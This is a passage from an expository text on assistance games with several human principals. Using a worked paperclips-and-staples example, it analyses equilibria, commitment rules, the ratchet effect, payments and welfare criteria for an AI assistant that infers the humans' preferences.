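Ada would not do this if she were the assistant's only principal. Making two paperclips would then lead to 90 paperclips, worth 43.2 to her, while making one of each would lead to 50 of each, worth 50. She would therefore make one of each, and the assistant would correctly infer that her taste is near the middle. Her taste and how the assistant interprets her choices are the same in both cases, but with Ben present she wants to offset his influence on the average.

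Ada's best action depends on what Ben does, so she has no dominant strategy. She should make paperclips if she expects him to make staples, but if he made paperclips, her two paperclips would lead to 90 more, and she would do better making staples to offset his. If she considers only these two possibilities, she should make paperclips when she is at least 69% sure that Ben will make staples. Fickinger and colleagues describe the multi-principal game as "no longer fully cooperative", and the example shows that this holds even when the assistant is impartial and its only objective is to maximise the sum.

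### Where the coordinator fails

**A human may refuse an instruction.** Suppose the coordinator gives both humans the map from the one-human equilibrium, under which anyone with θ between about 0.446 and 0.554 makes one of each item. Ada knows nothing about Ben except the prior. Her expected payoff, including her own items, is 46.5 if she obeys and 49.3 if she makes two staples instead. A human who makes one of each in effect leaves the decision to the other, since the assistant then makes 90 of whichever item the other made two of. In a common-payoff game, the best plan is always an equilibrium, but here a plan can maximize the sum of the humans' payoffs without being best for Ada.

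**The belief depends on a guess about strategies.** When human i takes action aᵢ, the assistant updates its belief b about θᵢ with Bayes' theorem:

b′(θᵢ) = b(θᵢ) · σᵢ(aᵢ | θᵢ) / Σ b(θ′ᵢ) · σᵢ(aᵢ | θ′ᵢ), with the sum over all possible θ′ᵢ.

Here σᵢ(aᵢ | θᵢ) is the probability that a human with parameter θᵢ takes action aᵢ. The coordinator knew σᵢ because it had issued the map. If the human doesn't have to follow that map, σᵢ is a conjecture. It is correct only if it matches what a human would want to do given the assistant's response, and that response depends on the belief, which in turn depends on σᵢ. Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis (2015), in *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information*, identify this circular dependence as the reason such equilibria are hard to compute, because neither the beliefs nor the strategies can be calculated first.

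The office-supplies game can be solved by hand. Suppose each human knows only the prior over the other's θ. If the assistant uses the one-human reading, everyone near the middle prefers to take a side, as Ada did. Humans with θ below 1/2 make two staples, and those above 1/2 make two paperclips. The assistant must then revise its reading, estimating θ as 1/4 from two staples and 3/4 from two paperclips. With these estimates, it makes 90 staples when both humans made staples, 90 paperclips when both made paperclips, and 50 of each when they differ.

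A human with parameter θ expects 47(1 − θ) + 25 from making staples and 47θ + 25 from making paperclips, so each still prefers to make the item they like better, which is worth at least 48.5. If the assistant interprets one of each as θ = 1/2, making one of each is worth 46 to everyone. Nobody gains by changing, so the strategies and beliefs form an equilibrium.

In this equilibrium, the humans behave exactly as classical inverse reinforcement learning assumes and do none of the teaching that helped the single human. The table compares the expected sum of both humans' payoffs, including the items they make themselves.

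| How the three play | Expected sum |
|---|---|
| Assistant ignores the humans and makes 50 of each | 103.0 |
| Both humans obey the one-human map, assistant infers | 121.7 |
| Equilibrium in which each human takes a side | 120.5 |
| Assistant sees both θs | 124.1 |

The average loss from the humans' disobedience is about 1.2, much less than the loss of 18.8 when Ada misled the assistant about a known Ben. The loss therefore depends heavily on how much the humans know about each other, because Ada can offset Ben's influence accurately only if she can predict him.

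**There may be many equilibria with different values.** The backward code from the one-human game is still available, and it gives an expected sum of 118.5, compared with 120.5 for the ordinary code. The players would agree that the ordinary code is better, but players need not agree in general. The couple choosing a film preferred different equilibria, and a coordinator cannot say which is the solution unless somebody first decides how to weigh the couple's payoffs.

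Disagreement between the humans also disrupts planning over several rounds. A planner who works backwards needs to know the value of reaching a given state with a given belief. In a common-payoff game, that value is one number, the best payoff the players can achieve from there. When payoffs differ, it is a list of payoffs, one for each player, and the list depends on which equilibrium they will play later. Choosing a different equilibrium for the last round can therefore change what the players want to do in the first.

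### One planner for each player

Nayyar and colleagues propose replacing the single coordinator with a group of virtual players, one for each real player. Each virtual player sees only the public information and chooses the corresponding real player's map. The virtual players all have the same information but different objectives. A set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium of the virtual players' game exactly when the corresponding strategies are a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

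The virtual players' game is then open to backward induction, provided the game meets a condition that comes below:

1. For every belief the players could hold in the last round, write down a one-round Bayesian game with that belief as its prior.
2. Find a Bayesian Nash equilibrium of each of these games and record every player's expected payoff.
3. Go back one round and do the same, but add to each player's payoff the recorded value of the belief that will follow.
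4. Repeat until the first round.

Nayyar and colleagues call the result a common-information-based Markov perfect equilibrium. "Markov" means the players can forget the public history and keep only the belief it leads to. "Perfect" means the strategies remain an equilibrium from any point in the virtual players' game onwards. Under their conditions, every finite game has at least one such equilibrium if players may randomise.

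Backward induction can greatly reduce the computation required. In a game where two humans and an assistant have three actions each, 27² = 729 public histories of actions are possible by the third round. If a human has eleven possible private values, a plan for that round must specify an action for each of the 11 × 729 = 8,019 combinations of value and history. This gives 3^8019 possible plans for the third round alone, a number with 3,827 digits. Backward induction requires solving at most 729 one-round games for that round, because each public history leads to only one belief.

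The condition is that beliefs must not depend on strategies. If two sets of past strategies could have produced the same public history, both must lead to the same belief about the state and everyone's private information. This holds, for example, when players tell each other, one round later, everything they saw and did. It generally fails if the delay is longer.

Assistance games violate this condition, because what the assistant can infer from Ada making two paperclips depends on which kinds of people would make two. The condition would hold if each human's taste were drawn independently of the past every round and everyone acted at the same time, since past actions would then give no information about current tastes. But that would defeat the purpose of the model, which is for the assistant to learn something it can use later.

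Nayyar and colleagues also explain what goes wrong when beliefs depend on strategies. Suppose everyone expects a player to use one strategy and she secretly uses another. The others update their belief as if she had used the first, so their belief is wrong. She knows both the belief they hold and the one they would hold if they knew her strategy. Her best next move may depend on both, so she can no longer treat the public belief as a complete summary of the past.

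### Solving for strategies and beliefs together

Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis drop the condition. Their method is designed for games with what they call signalling, where a player's action reveals private information that matters to somebody's later decisions. Their solution concept, perfect Bayesian equilibrium, consists of strategies and beliefs. At every point in the game, each player's strategy must be a best response given that player's beliefs, and the beliefs must follow from the strategies by Bayes' theorem wherever it applies.

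Their model has finitely many rounds, states and actions. Every player sees the public state and all actions, and each player also has a private state. The private states start out independent and change independently, given the actions. An N-human assistance game with finite sets and a fixed number of rounds fits this description if the humans' θs are independent. Each θᵢ is then a private state that never changes, and the assistant has no private state. If the humans' tastes are correlated, as those of friends or colleagues often are, the game falls outside the model.

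As before, the planner works backwards and solves a Bayesian game for every belief, but each stage now has two unknowns, the players' strategies and the rule for updating beliefs. The strategies have to be an equilibrium given the rule, and the rule has to follow from the strategies. A pair that meets both requirements is a fixed point. Ouyang and colleagues note that if there are several, different choices lead to different equilibria of the whole game. The planner also can't list the relevant beliefs in advance, because they depend on strategies it hasn't found yet.

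*A systematic process for evaluating structured perfect Bayesian equilibria in dynamic games* (Vasal, Sinha and Anastasopoulos, 2015) develops a closely related method. In a structured equilibrium, each player's action depends only on the public belief and that player's current type. The method also requires independent types and public actions. Its algorithm works backwards to find what the players would do under every belief, then forwards from the prior to find which beliefs arise.

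A player in such a game does not face an ordinary Markov decision process, even if all the other players' strategies are known. Adding the public belief to the state does not fix this, because the rule that updates the belief depends on the player's own strategy, which is what the player is trying to choose. One solution is to fix the update rule first, using a proposed equilibrium strategy for everyone. The player then chooses a best response while the others continue to interpret that player's actions according to the proposal. If the best response is the proposed strategy itself, the proposal is part of an equilibrium.

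Ada's calculation has the same structure. When she considers making paperclips, she can't also change what the assistant infers from that choice, because the inference depends on what it expects people with each θ to do.

Vasal and colleagues prove that this procedure can find every structured equilibrium. They compare each player's strategy with all possible alternatives, including those that use the full history, so their result doesn't assume that players are limited to structured strategies. They also show that structured strategies can produce any combination of expected payoffs that more complicated strategies can. However, when a structured strategy replaces a complicated one with the same payoffs, the result may no longer be an equilibrium, so the method can miss some equilibria.

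The equilibria also depend on what players infer from an action that nobody takes in equilibrium, since Bayes' theorem doesn't determine that inference. In the two-human equilibrium above, nobody makes one of each. If someone did, the assistant could estimate that person's θ at anywhere from about 0.14 to 0.86 and the equilibrium would still hold. If the estimate were below 0.14, indicating an extreme taste for staples, the assistant would make 90 staples whatever the other human had done. Humans who prefer staples strongly enough would then switch to making one of each, and the equilibrium would no longer hold.

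### Whether such equilibria exist

Every finite game of this kind has a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. It is harder to prove that there is one in which the players base their actions only on the public belief and their private information, because the standard existence proof requires each player's expected payoff to change continuously with the strategies. In these games, the payoff can jump.

Ouyang and colleagues give an example with two users who share a communication channel. Each may or may not have a packet waiting, and if both transmit at once, neither packet gets through. Suppose it is the last round and the public belief gives the second user a 50% chance of having a packet. If it gives the first user a chance just below 2/3, then in the equilibrium Ouyang and colleagues calculate, both users transmit whenever they have a packet, and a first user with a packet has an expected payoff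 of 0. If that chance rises slightly to 2/3, the second user stays silent and that first user's expected payoff jumps to 1.

The office-supplies game has similar jumps. When the average estimate passes 4/9, the assistant switches from 90 staples to 50 of each. At the threshold, both outputs have the same expected sum, so the assistant is indifferent between them. But the output's value to Ada jumps from 46.8 to 50, and its value to Ben drops from 72 to 50.

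In 2015 Ouyang and colleagues proved that these equilibria exist, but only for games in which players can't influence the private states and their private information doesn't affect their own payoffs. This excludes assistance games, because θᵢ affects human i's own payoff more than anyone else's. They conjectured that the equilibria also exist in their general model. *A Unified Approach to Dynamic Decision Problems with Asymmetric Information* (2018) gives conditions that guarantee the existence of a related kind of equilibrium, and *Existence of structured perfect Bayesian equilibrium in dynamic games of asymmetric information* (2020) addresses the existence of the structured kind.

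Even if a particular kind of equilibrium provably exists and is unique, that does not mean the players should use it. *Common Information based Markov Perfect Equilibria for Linear-Gaussian Games with Asymmetric Information* (2014) studies games with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and normally distributed noise. Under its assumptions, there is exactly one common-information-based Markov perfect equilibrium, but the same game may have several other Nash equilibria.

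### Complete opposition is easier than partial disagreement

In one respect, the problem becomes easier again when the players' interests are strictly opposed. *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) studies a game with almost the same definition as CIRL, except that one player receives R and the other receives −R. The intended application is computer security, where an attacker knows their own aim, θ, and a defender has to infer it while protecting the network. The attacker may therefore disguise their aim, as the Allies did with Operation Fortitude before the Normandy landings, a historical example given in the paper.

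They note that nobody can turn this game into a single planner's problem as in CIRL. It nevertheless has a recursion on beliefs:

v(s, b) = max over the attacker's strategies, min over the defender's, of the expected value of [R + γ · v(s′, b′)].

Here v(s, b) is the value of the game when the state is s and the belief about θ is b, and each of the two strategies covers a single round. Repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any first guess at v converges to the correct value.

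The recursion works because the players' payoffs are strictly opposed, so every equilibrium gives the attacker the same expected payoff. The planner can therefore assign a single value to each state and belief, as in a common-payoff game, without knowing which equilibrium the players will choose later.

The belief b′ still depends on the attacker's strategy, which the attacker knows and the defender doesn't, so only the attacker can calculate b′. Zhang and colleagues solve the defender's side with a second, "dual" game, in which the defender keeps track of one number for each possible θ instead of a belief. In their simulations of a network under attack, the resulting strategies did better than those from earlier methods that infer rewards from equilibrium play and then treat the rewards as fixed.

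These results don't carry over to several humans with an assistant. The recursion requires two players with strictly opposed payoffs, and only one of them may have private information. In the N-human game, every human has private information, and an assistant that maximises the sum of their rewards is not opposed to any of them. If two humans were strictly opposed, so that R₂ = −R₁, the sum would always be zero and the assistant would have no reason to prefer one action to another. Most disagreements are only partial. Ada and Ben would both rather have 90 staples than an empty cupboard, but they disagree about whether 90 staples are better than 50 of each.

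### How hard the general problem is

The methods above rely on special features such as public actions and independent types. Without them, partially observed games with several self-interested players are in general at least as hard as the cooperative case, where deciding whether a team can reach a given expected reward is already NEXP-complete. *Competition Adds Complexity* (Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2007) proves that, with two competing teams, deciding whether one of them has a strategy with a positive expected reward is complete for NEXP^NP. This class contains the problems that a NEXP algorithm can solve if it can also call a solver for problems in NP, such as scheduling or route-finding puzzles whose solutions are quick to check.

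The extra power reflects the need to search through the opponents' replies to every candidate strategy, since a competing team's joint strategy must remain good whatever the other team does. A cooperating team only has to find a good joint strategy.

This statement concerns the hardest games in the class, in which players may keep receiving private observations throughout. In an assistance game, each human's only private information is θᵢ, which they learn at the start. With one human, that restriction reduces the problem from a decentralised POMDP to an ordinary one. With several humans who disagree, it still keeps the hidden state small, but the planner must solve a fixed point at every belief.

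## An assistant bound by a rule and an assistant free to respond

So far, the assistant has waited for Ada and Ben to act and then done whatever looked best for the sum of their payoffs. It could instead announce beforehand a rule for responding to every possible demonstration, and keep to that rule even if another action later looks better. Both assistants maximise welfare, but the humans play a different game with each.

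### Two meanings of "maximise welfare"

A response rule g gives the assistant's action, or a lottery over its actions, for every combination of demonstrations the humans might make. The game with a bound assistant has three steps:

1. The assistant announces g and can't change it afterwards.
2. Each human, knowing g and their own θ, demonstrates.
3. The assistant does what g prescribes.

Once g is fixed, the humans play an ordinary Bayesian game among themselves. The assistant anticipates this and announces the rule whose equilibrium has the highest expected W. This is a Stackelberg equilibrium with the assistant as leader and the humans as followers.

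The free assistant makes no announcement, so the solution concept is perfect Bayesian equilibrium, introduced in the previous section. The assistant's response to every demonstration must therefore maximize expected W under its belief at that point.

The free assistant also has a response rule in a sense, because in equilibrium the humans correctly predict what it will do. But each of its responses must be the best one at the time, whereas a bound assistant can commit to responses that it would not choose when the time comes.

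### Why commitment can't lower the best attainable value

If the assistant commits to the responses it gives in any equilibrium of the game with a free assistant, each human is already choosing a best response to them, so nobody has a reason to change and expected welfare stays the same. The bound assistant can also choose from many rules that a free assistant could not follow, so its best attainable value is at least as high. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, make the same point about leaders in general, who can always secure the value of their favourite Nash equilibrium by committing to their part of it.

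They add that this requires commitment to lotteries. A leader who can commit only to a definite action may do worse than in equilibrium. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, a player who must announce "rock" beforehand will lose every time.

In *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (2004), von Stengel and Zamir compare two-player games with and without a leader. They find that the set of payoffs a leader can get is at least as good as the set of Nash equilibrium payoffs the same player can get when both move at once, and that in almost all games the leader's set contains only one value. The published version, *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (2010), extends the analysis to a wider class of games.

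With several followers, the humans' game under a rule may have good and bad equilibria. Suppose an assistant tells the couple from the background section that it will book whichever film both ask for, and nothing if they ask for different films. This rule recreates their original game, in which their payoffs add up to 3 if they coordinate, but the expected sum is 4/3 in the equilibrium where both randomise. A free assistant would book one of the films whatever they asked for and always get 3. Sauerberg and Oesterheld avoid this problem by assuming that the followers play the equilibrium the leader likes best. Commitment can therefore lower the value the assistant actually gets, even though it can't lower the best attainable value.

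When everyone has the same payoff, commitment doesn't raise the best attainable value, because the best joint strategy is already an equilibrium without any announcement. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues noted this for one human, and it holds for any number.

### One demonstration from Ada

Suppose everyone knows that Ben's θ is 0.2. Ada's θ is either 0.48, with probability 0.7, or 0.9, with probability 0.3. The first type of Ada has a mild taste for staples, and the second has a strong taste for paperclips. Only she knows which type she is. She makes two items for herself, and the assistant then fills the shared cupboard. Welfare counts only what goes into the cupboard, although Ada also cares about the items she keeps. (The calculations are this reference's own.)

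| Assistant makes | Mild Ada | Strong Ada | Ben | Sum if mild | Sum if strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 staples | 46.8 | 9 | 72 | 118.8 | 81 |
| 50 of each | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 90 paperclips | 43.2 | 81 | 18 | 61.2 | 99 |

An assistant that could see Ada's θ would make 90 staples for the mild type and 50 of each for the strong type. Expected welfare would be 0.7 × 118.8 + 0.3 × 100 = 113.16. An assistant that knew only the odds would make 90 staples and get 0.7 × 118.8 + 0.3 × 81 = 107.46. Knowing Ada's type therefore raises expected welfare by 5.70.

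If Ben were not there, neither type would gain by imitating the other, and the free assistant could learn Ada's type without difficulty.

**The free assistant learns nothing it can use.** Let p be the probability it assigns to the strong type after seeing what Ada made. Making 90 staples has an expected sum of 118.8 − 37.8p, which is above 100 when p is below about 0.497. The assistant never makes 90 paperclips, because the sum would be only 99 even if Ada is strong, while making 50 of each gives 100.

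Suppose there were an equilibrium in which some demonstration raised p above 0.497, so that the assistant made 50 of each. The assistant's beliefs must average to the prior of 0.3, so a mild Ada must sometimes make a different demonstration that leaves p below 0.3 and leads to 90 staples. She would gain 3.2 from the cupboard by switching to the first demonstration and lose at most 0.08 on her own items. She would therefore always switch, which contradicts the assumption. So in every equilibrium p stays at or below 0.497, making 90 staples is always at least as good as the alternatives, and expected welfare is 107.46.

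In equilibrium, a strong Ada makes two paperclips, and a mild Ada does the same about 43% of the time and otherwise makes two staples. Two paperclips raise p from 0.3 to the point where the assistant is indifferent between making 90 staples and making 50 of each. It then makes 50 of each with probability 1/40, just often enough to offset the 0.08 a mild Ada loses on her own items. The assistant learns something about Ada, but does no better than it would by ignoring her.

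**A bound assistant can make imitation unattractive.** Suppose it announces that it will respond to two paperclips with 50 of each with probability r, and with 90 paperclips otherwise. It will respond to anything else with 90 staples. A mild Ada who makes two staples gets 1.04 + 46.8 = 47.84. If she makes two paperclips, she gets

0.96 + 50r + 43.2(1 − r) = 44.16 + 6.8r,

which is no better than 47.84 if r is at most about 0.541. At r = 0.54 she strictly prefers to make two staples. A strong Ada gets about 66 from two paperclips and at most 10 from anything else, so she makes two paperclips. The demonstration now reveals Ada's type, and expected welfare is

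0.7 × 118.8 + 0.3 × (0.54 × 100 + 0.46 × 99) ≈ 113.02.

This is only 0.14 less than it would be if the assistant could see θ. To achieve it, the assistant must make 90 paperclips almost half the time when Ada is strong, even though it knows that she is strong and that 50 of each would be better. It uses paperclips as the deterrent because they discourage imitation with little loss of welfare. Replacing 50 of each with 90 paperclips lowers welfare by 1 and makes imitation 6.8 less attractive to a mild Ada, whereas using 90 staples would lower welfare by 19 and make imitation only 3.2 less attractive.

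A rule without a lottery does almost as well. If the assistant always responds to two paperclips with 90 paperclips, the types still separate, and expected welfare is 0.7 × 118.8 + 0.3 × 99 = 112.86.

But a badly chosen rule can be worse than none. Suppose the assistant commits to taking Ada's demonstration at face value, so it treats two paperclips as proof that she is strong and responds by making 50 of each. Both types of Ada then make two paperclips, and welfare is always 100.

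| Assistant | Expected welfare |
|---|---|
| Bound to take Ada at face value | 100.00 |
| Ignores Ada and makes 90 staples | 107.46 |
| Free, in any equilibrium | 107.46 |
| Bound by the best rule without a lottery | 112.86 |
| Bound by the best rule | 113.02 |
| Sees θ | 113.16 |

Commitment raises the sum but does not benefit everybody. A strong Ada's expected payoff, including her own items, rises from about 11.8 to 66.0, and a mild Ada gets about 47.84 either way. Ben would prefer the free assistant, because commitment lowers his expected payoff from the cupboard from 71.7 to 61.0. He had benefited from the free assistant's inability to learn from Ada.

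### Which meaning the literature uses

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' 2016 paper, the assistant is free to respond. After the learning phase, the robot does whatever is best given its belief, and it doesn't need to be able to bind itself to a rule because the optimal policy pair is an equilibrium. In their navigation experiment, however, the robot runs a fixed inference algorithm, and the human looks for the best demonstration for that algorithm.

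Fickinger and colleagues use the fixed-algorithm structure in both of their 2020 papers. In July, they defined a mechanism as a function from the humans' demonstrations to the robot's policy, and analysed the game it creates among the humans. In December, they wrote the function as g and had each human choose the demonstration τᵢ that maximises the expected value of Rᵢ(g(τᵢ, τ₋ᵢ)), where τ₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's demonstrations. The robot does not reconsider its response in either paper when it sees what the humans have done.

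A robot can commit to a function without committing to the best one. The December paper gives the robot the goal of maximising W of the humans' true rewards, but the standard learning methods it analyses were designed for people who demonstrate honestly. A robot that uses these methods resembles the assistant that takes Ada at face value. It has the disadvantage of being predictable, and its commitment does not discourage misleading choices. Both papers then look for better functions, mainly ones that are straightforward mechanisms. Finding a straightforward mechanism is more demanding than the Stackelberg problem, because each human must have a strategy that is best whatever the others do, not just a best response to what they are expected to do.

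The July paper also uses "explore-then-commit", but in a different sense, for a robot that observes the humans' choices for a fixed time and then settles on one option. A free assistant could do that too.

Finding the best rule can be computationally hard. Sauerberg and Oesterheld study a leader who can commit to a strategy and to payments that depend on the outcome. They prove that the best commitment is NP-hard to compute if there is one follower with private preferences. It is also NP-hard with two followers whose preferences everyone knows, even if the leader has only one action and can influence them only through payments. Ada's case was easy because she had only two types and the assistant had only three actions.

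### How much commitment is enough

An assistant may be bound by a rule only some of the time. Iakovlev (2026), in *Adversarial Elicitation*, studies a decision-maker who receives a message from an informed person. The decision-maker announces a rule and chooses the probability χ that it will bind. When the rule does not bind, the decision-maker responds to the message as seems best. One interpretation is that an algorithm handles a share χ of loan or bail decisions and human officials handle the rest.

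In Ada's example, χ = 0.46 is enough. Suppose the rule prescribes 90 paperclips whenever Ada makes two paperclips, and 90 staples otherwise. If the types separate, an assistant that turns out to be free will respond to two paperclips with 50 of each, because it thinks that is best. A mild Ada who considers imitating the strong type therefore faces 90 paperclips with probability 0.46 and 50 of each with probability 0.54, the same lottery as under the best full commitment.

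Iakovlev studies a setting where full commitment fails. The informed person's payoff depends only on the action taken, and they prefer a higher action whatever the facts. They will therefore send different messages under a fully binding rule only if those messages are equally attractive, and then they lose nothing by choosing among them at random. Iakovlev judges every rule by its worst equilibrium in which the person uses at least two messages. By this standard, full commitment guarantees no more than having no information at all.

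Partial commitment avoids the problem. Suppose the state is low or high, and the ideal action is 0 in the low state and 1 in the high state. The rule prescribes 0 after the message "low" and 1 after "high", and it binds half the time. The person will use both messages only if they lead to the same average action. When the rule doesn't bind, the decision-maker must therefore respond to "low" with 1 and to "high" with 0. Those responses make sense only if the person sends "low" in the high state and "high" in the low state, which fully reveals the state.

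This rule is only an illustration, because it requires exactly the wrong action whenever it binds. In the best rules Iakovlev finds, the person chooses between two messages, and the decision-maker is bound in most cases but not all. The rare free decisions keep the messages informative, so the bound decisions can be based on them.

His argument against full commitment doesn't apply to Ada. Her payoff depends on her type, so the assistant can choose lotteries that the two types rank differently. At r = 0.54, each type strictly prefers her own demonstration and would do worse by choosing at random. The argument would matter for an assistant whose principals all wanted the same thing regardless of the facts, such as departments that each want the largest possible budget.

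### The temptation to revise the rule

Suppose Ada has made two paperclips and the lottery has selected 90 more. The assistant now knows that she is strong, so it no longer has any reason to deter a mild Ada, and it could raise welfare by 1 by making 50 of each instead. But if Ada had expected the assistant to switch, she would have made two paperclips even if she were mild, and the whole gain of about 5.56 over the free assistant would have disappeared.

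Automation is one way to make a commitment credible, and Iakovlev interprets full commitment as a fully automated decision. The commitment is credible only if Ada knows the rule and nobody can change it between her demonstration and the assistant's response. Whether the assistant is bound also depends on what the designers automate. A program that carries out g is bound, but a program that has W as its objective and works out the best action after seeing the demonstration is free, even if it is fully automated. The usual description of an assistance game, in which the assistant does its best for people given what it has learned about them, fits the second program.

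**Reputation** could also hold the assistant to its rule. Suppose a new colleague takes Ada's place every month, with a taste drawn from the same odds, and all colleagues hear how the assistant treated their predecessors. If the assistant breaks its rule, it gains 1 once, but future colleagues will then expect it to act freely. The rule without a lottery is worth 5.40 a month compared with the free equilibrium, so the assistant should keep to it unless it cares very little about later months.

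The lottery makes this harder, because if the assistant makes 50 of each after seeing two paperclips, nobody can tell whether the lottery came out that way or the assistant cheated. Under the rule without a lottery, that response would be an obvious breach. Giving up the lottery lowers expected welfare by 0.16 a month, which is a modest loss in exchange for a promise that colleagues can check.

The humans' interests also offer some protection against a broken promise. Once a strong Ada has revealed herself, Ben would like the assistant to break its promise, since he values 50 of each at 50 and 90 paperclips at only 18. But Ada would object, because 90 paperclips are worth 81 to her and 50 of each only 50. An assistant that needed everyone's agreement to revise its rule would therefore have to keep its promise.

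### The ratchet effect

The problem is harder if Ada deals with the assistant repeatedly. In a planned economy, a factory that exceeded its quota could expect a higher quota the next year, so its managers had a reason to produce less than they could. Economists call this the ratchet effect. It arises whenever people know that what they reveal today will later be used by someone who isn't bound by today's promises.

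Suppose Ada demonstrates once, and the assistant then fills the cupboard every month but is bound by the rule only in the first month. From the second month on, it makes 90 staples if it believes Ada is mild and 50 of each if it believes she is strong. A mild Ada who imitates the strong type gains another 3.2 in every later month.

Over two months, a mild Ada gets 1.04 + 46.8 + 46.8 = 94.64 if she makes two staples and 0.96 + 43.2 + 6.8r + 50 = 94.16 + 6.8r if she makes two paperclips. She is deterred from making paperclips only if r is at most about 0.07, so in the first month the assistant has to respond to two paperclips with 90 more at least 93% of the time, compared with 46% when only one month mattered.

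With three months, even guaranteed paperclips are not enough to separate the types, because a mild Ada gets 141.44 from making two staples and 144.16 from making two paperclips. The assistant could still separate them by treating a mild Ada more generously in the first month, with 50 of each instead of 90 staples, but that would lower welfare by 18.8 each time.

*Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* (2018) analyses this kind of problem. Today's decision-maker has to obtain information while making sure that later decisions are sequentially rational, meaning that each is the best one given what the decision-maker knows at the time. The paper shows that an outcome that doesn't reveal what the person reported may help. With full commitment this secrecy has no value, because the decision-maker can learn the report and promise not to misuse it. The paper also considers a decision-maker who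 sees only whether the relationship is continuing, not the outcome of earlier rounds. Such a decision-maker may be able to do as well as with full commitment, unless the fact that the relationship continues is itself revealing.

Assistance games usually make this kind of secrecy impossible, because everyone sees everyone's actions. An assistant that deleted Ada's demonstration after the first month could separate the types as before and get 113.02 in that month, but in each later month it would have only the prior and would get 107.46. Ada would also have to believe that it had deleted the demonstration, so the assistant would be replacing one commitment with another.

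### When the principals can pay

The humans in these games can influence the assistant only through what it infers about them. Economists have long studied a different case, common agency, in which several principals offer payments to a single agent. In B. Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston's 1986 model, each principal commits to a payment schedule, and the agent is then free to do what is best for itself.

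Suppose the assistant cares only about money, Ada is mild, everyone knows both people's tastes, and payoffs are measured in euros. Ada would pay up to €3.20 to get 50 of each instead of 90 staples, and Ben would pay up to €22 to prevent it. In one equilibrium, Ada offers €3.20 for 50 of each, Ben offers €3.20 for 90 staples, and the assistant makes the staples. This outcome has the highest possible sum of payoffs, even though the assistant wasn't trying to maximise welfare. Ada can't gain by exaggerating her taste, because to change the result she would have to outbid Ben and pay more than the change is worth to her.

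Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain why economists and AI researchers start with different problems. An economist's agent is a person with their own desires, so the principal has to offer incentives. The artificial assistant in their model has no desires of its own, and the only difficulty is that it doesn't know what the human wants. When there are several humans who disagree, the incentive problem returns, but it concerns the humans instead of the assistant.

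Payments could also solve that problem. The July paper by Fickinger and colleagues mentions mechanisms that charge people for the effects of their choices on others. The assistant could charge Ada €22 for making two paperclips, the amount Ben loses when the cupboard holds 50 of each instead of 90 staples. A strong Ada would pay this, since 50 of each are worth 41 more to her than 90 staples, and a mild Ada would not. The assistant could then do what is best for each type and reach the full 113.16, if welfare again counts only the cupboard. It would still have to commit to the fee, but no longer to making paperclips that it considers second best.

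In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's model, the leader pays the followers instead, and in some games she needs to commit to both payments and actions. The table shows their example, with the leader's payoff first in each cell.

| Follower plays | Leader plays Top | Leader plays Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Left | −1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Middle | −1, −2 | 0, 2 |
| Right | −1, 0 | 0, 1 |

Bottom is always better for the leader, so without commitment she plays it. The follower then plays Middle, and she gets 0. She can instead commit to playing Top a third of the time and to paying the follower 1 whenever the result is Bottom and Left. Left, Middle and Right are then each worth 2/3 to the follower. If he breaks the tie in her favour and plays Left, her expected payoff is 1/3. Playing Top deters Middle, just as the threat of paperclips deterred a mild Ada, and the payment makes Left as attractive as Right.

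In their December paper, Fickinger and colleagues rule out payments between the humans and the AI system. In discussing votes that cost money, they also note that willingness to pay is a poor guide to utility when people have unequal wealth. €22 might mean little to Ada if she were rich and a great deal if she were poor, so the fee would partly measure her wealth instead of her taste.

### Welfare at each step or over the whole

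The choice of W affects whether commitment matters. If the assistant in Ada's example maximised the minimum payoff instead of the sum, it would make 50 of each, whichever type Ada was. The person who did worse would then get 50, compared with at most 46.8 from 90 staples and 18 from 90 paperclips. Since the response wouldn't depend on Ada's type, she would have no reason to mislead the assistant, and a free assistant would do as well as a bound one.

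The minimum raises a different problem that the sum doesn't. Taking the minimum at each step, as in the July 2020 paper, can favour a different plan from taking the minimum of the people's totals, as in the December paper. Suppose that on each of two days the assistant can give two people payoffs of (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.4, 0.4). Taking the minimum each day favours (0.4, 0.4) both times, which gives each person a total of 0.8, while taking the minimum of the totals favours (1, 0) on one day and (0, 1) on the other, which gives each person a total of 1.

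| Plan | Totals | Minimum of totals | Sum of daily minima |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), then (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.4, 0.4) on both days | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| (1, 0), then (0.4, 0.4) | 1.4 and 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

An assistant that looks at totals lets the two people take turns. One that looks at each day separately gives them 0.4 each on both days, which leaves both worse off overall. Applying the minimum to each day makes sense if a bad day can't be made up for later, as with food or medicine, but less sense for something like music in a shared office.

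Looking at each day separately makes planning easier, because the assistant's reward depends only on the current state and actions, so it can plan backwards in the usual way. With totals, the state must also include what each person has already received, since the best choice on the second day depends on who benefited on the first.

An assistant that forgets past payoffs may break its own plan. Suppose it chooses (1, 0) on the first day and intends to choose (0, 1) on the second. On the second day, it considers only the payoffs still to come. The minimum of (0, 1) is 0 and the minimum of (0.4, 0.4) is 0.4, so it chooses (0.4, 0.4), and the person who waited gets 0.4 instead of 1. To avoid this, the assistant must either remember past payoffs or be committed to the original plan, even though neither person has private information.

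Uncertainty raises the same question as time. When the July paper's robot is unsure about the humans' rewards, it calculates W for each possible set of rewards and then takes the average. If W is the sum, averaging the rewards first gives the same result, which is why a single human's mean θ was enough in the office-supplies game. If W is the minimum, the order matters. Suppose an action gives one person 50 for certain and gives the other either 90 or 10 with equal probability. Both people's average payoffs are 50, so averaging first gives a minimum of 50. Taking the minimum first gives 50 in one case and 10 in the other, for an average of 30.

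## An assistant for two people with different beliefs

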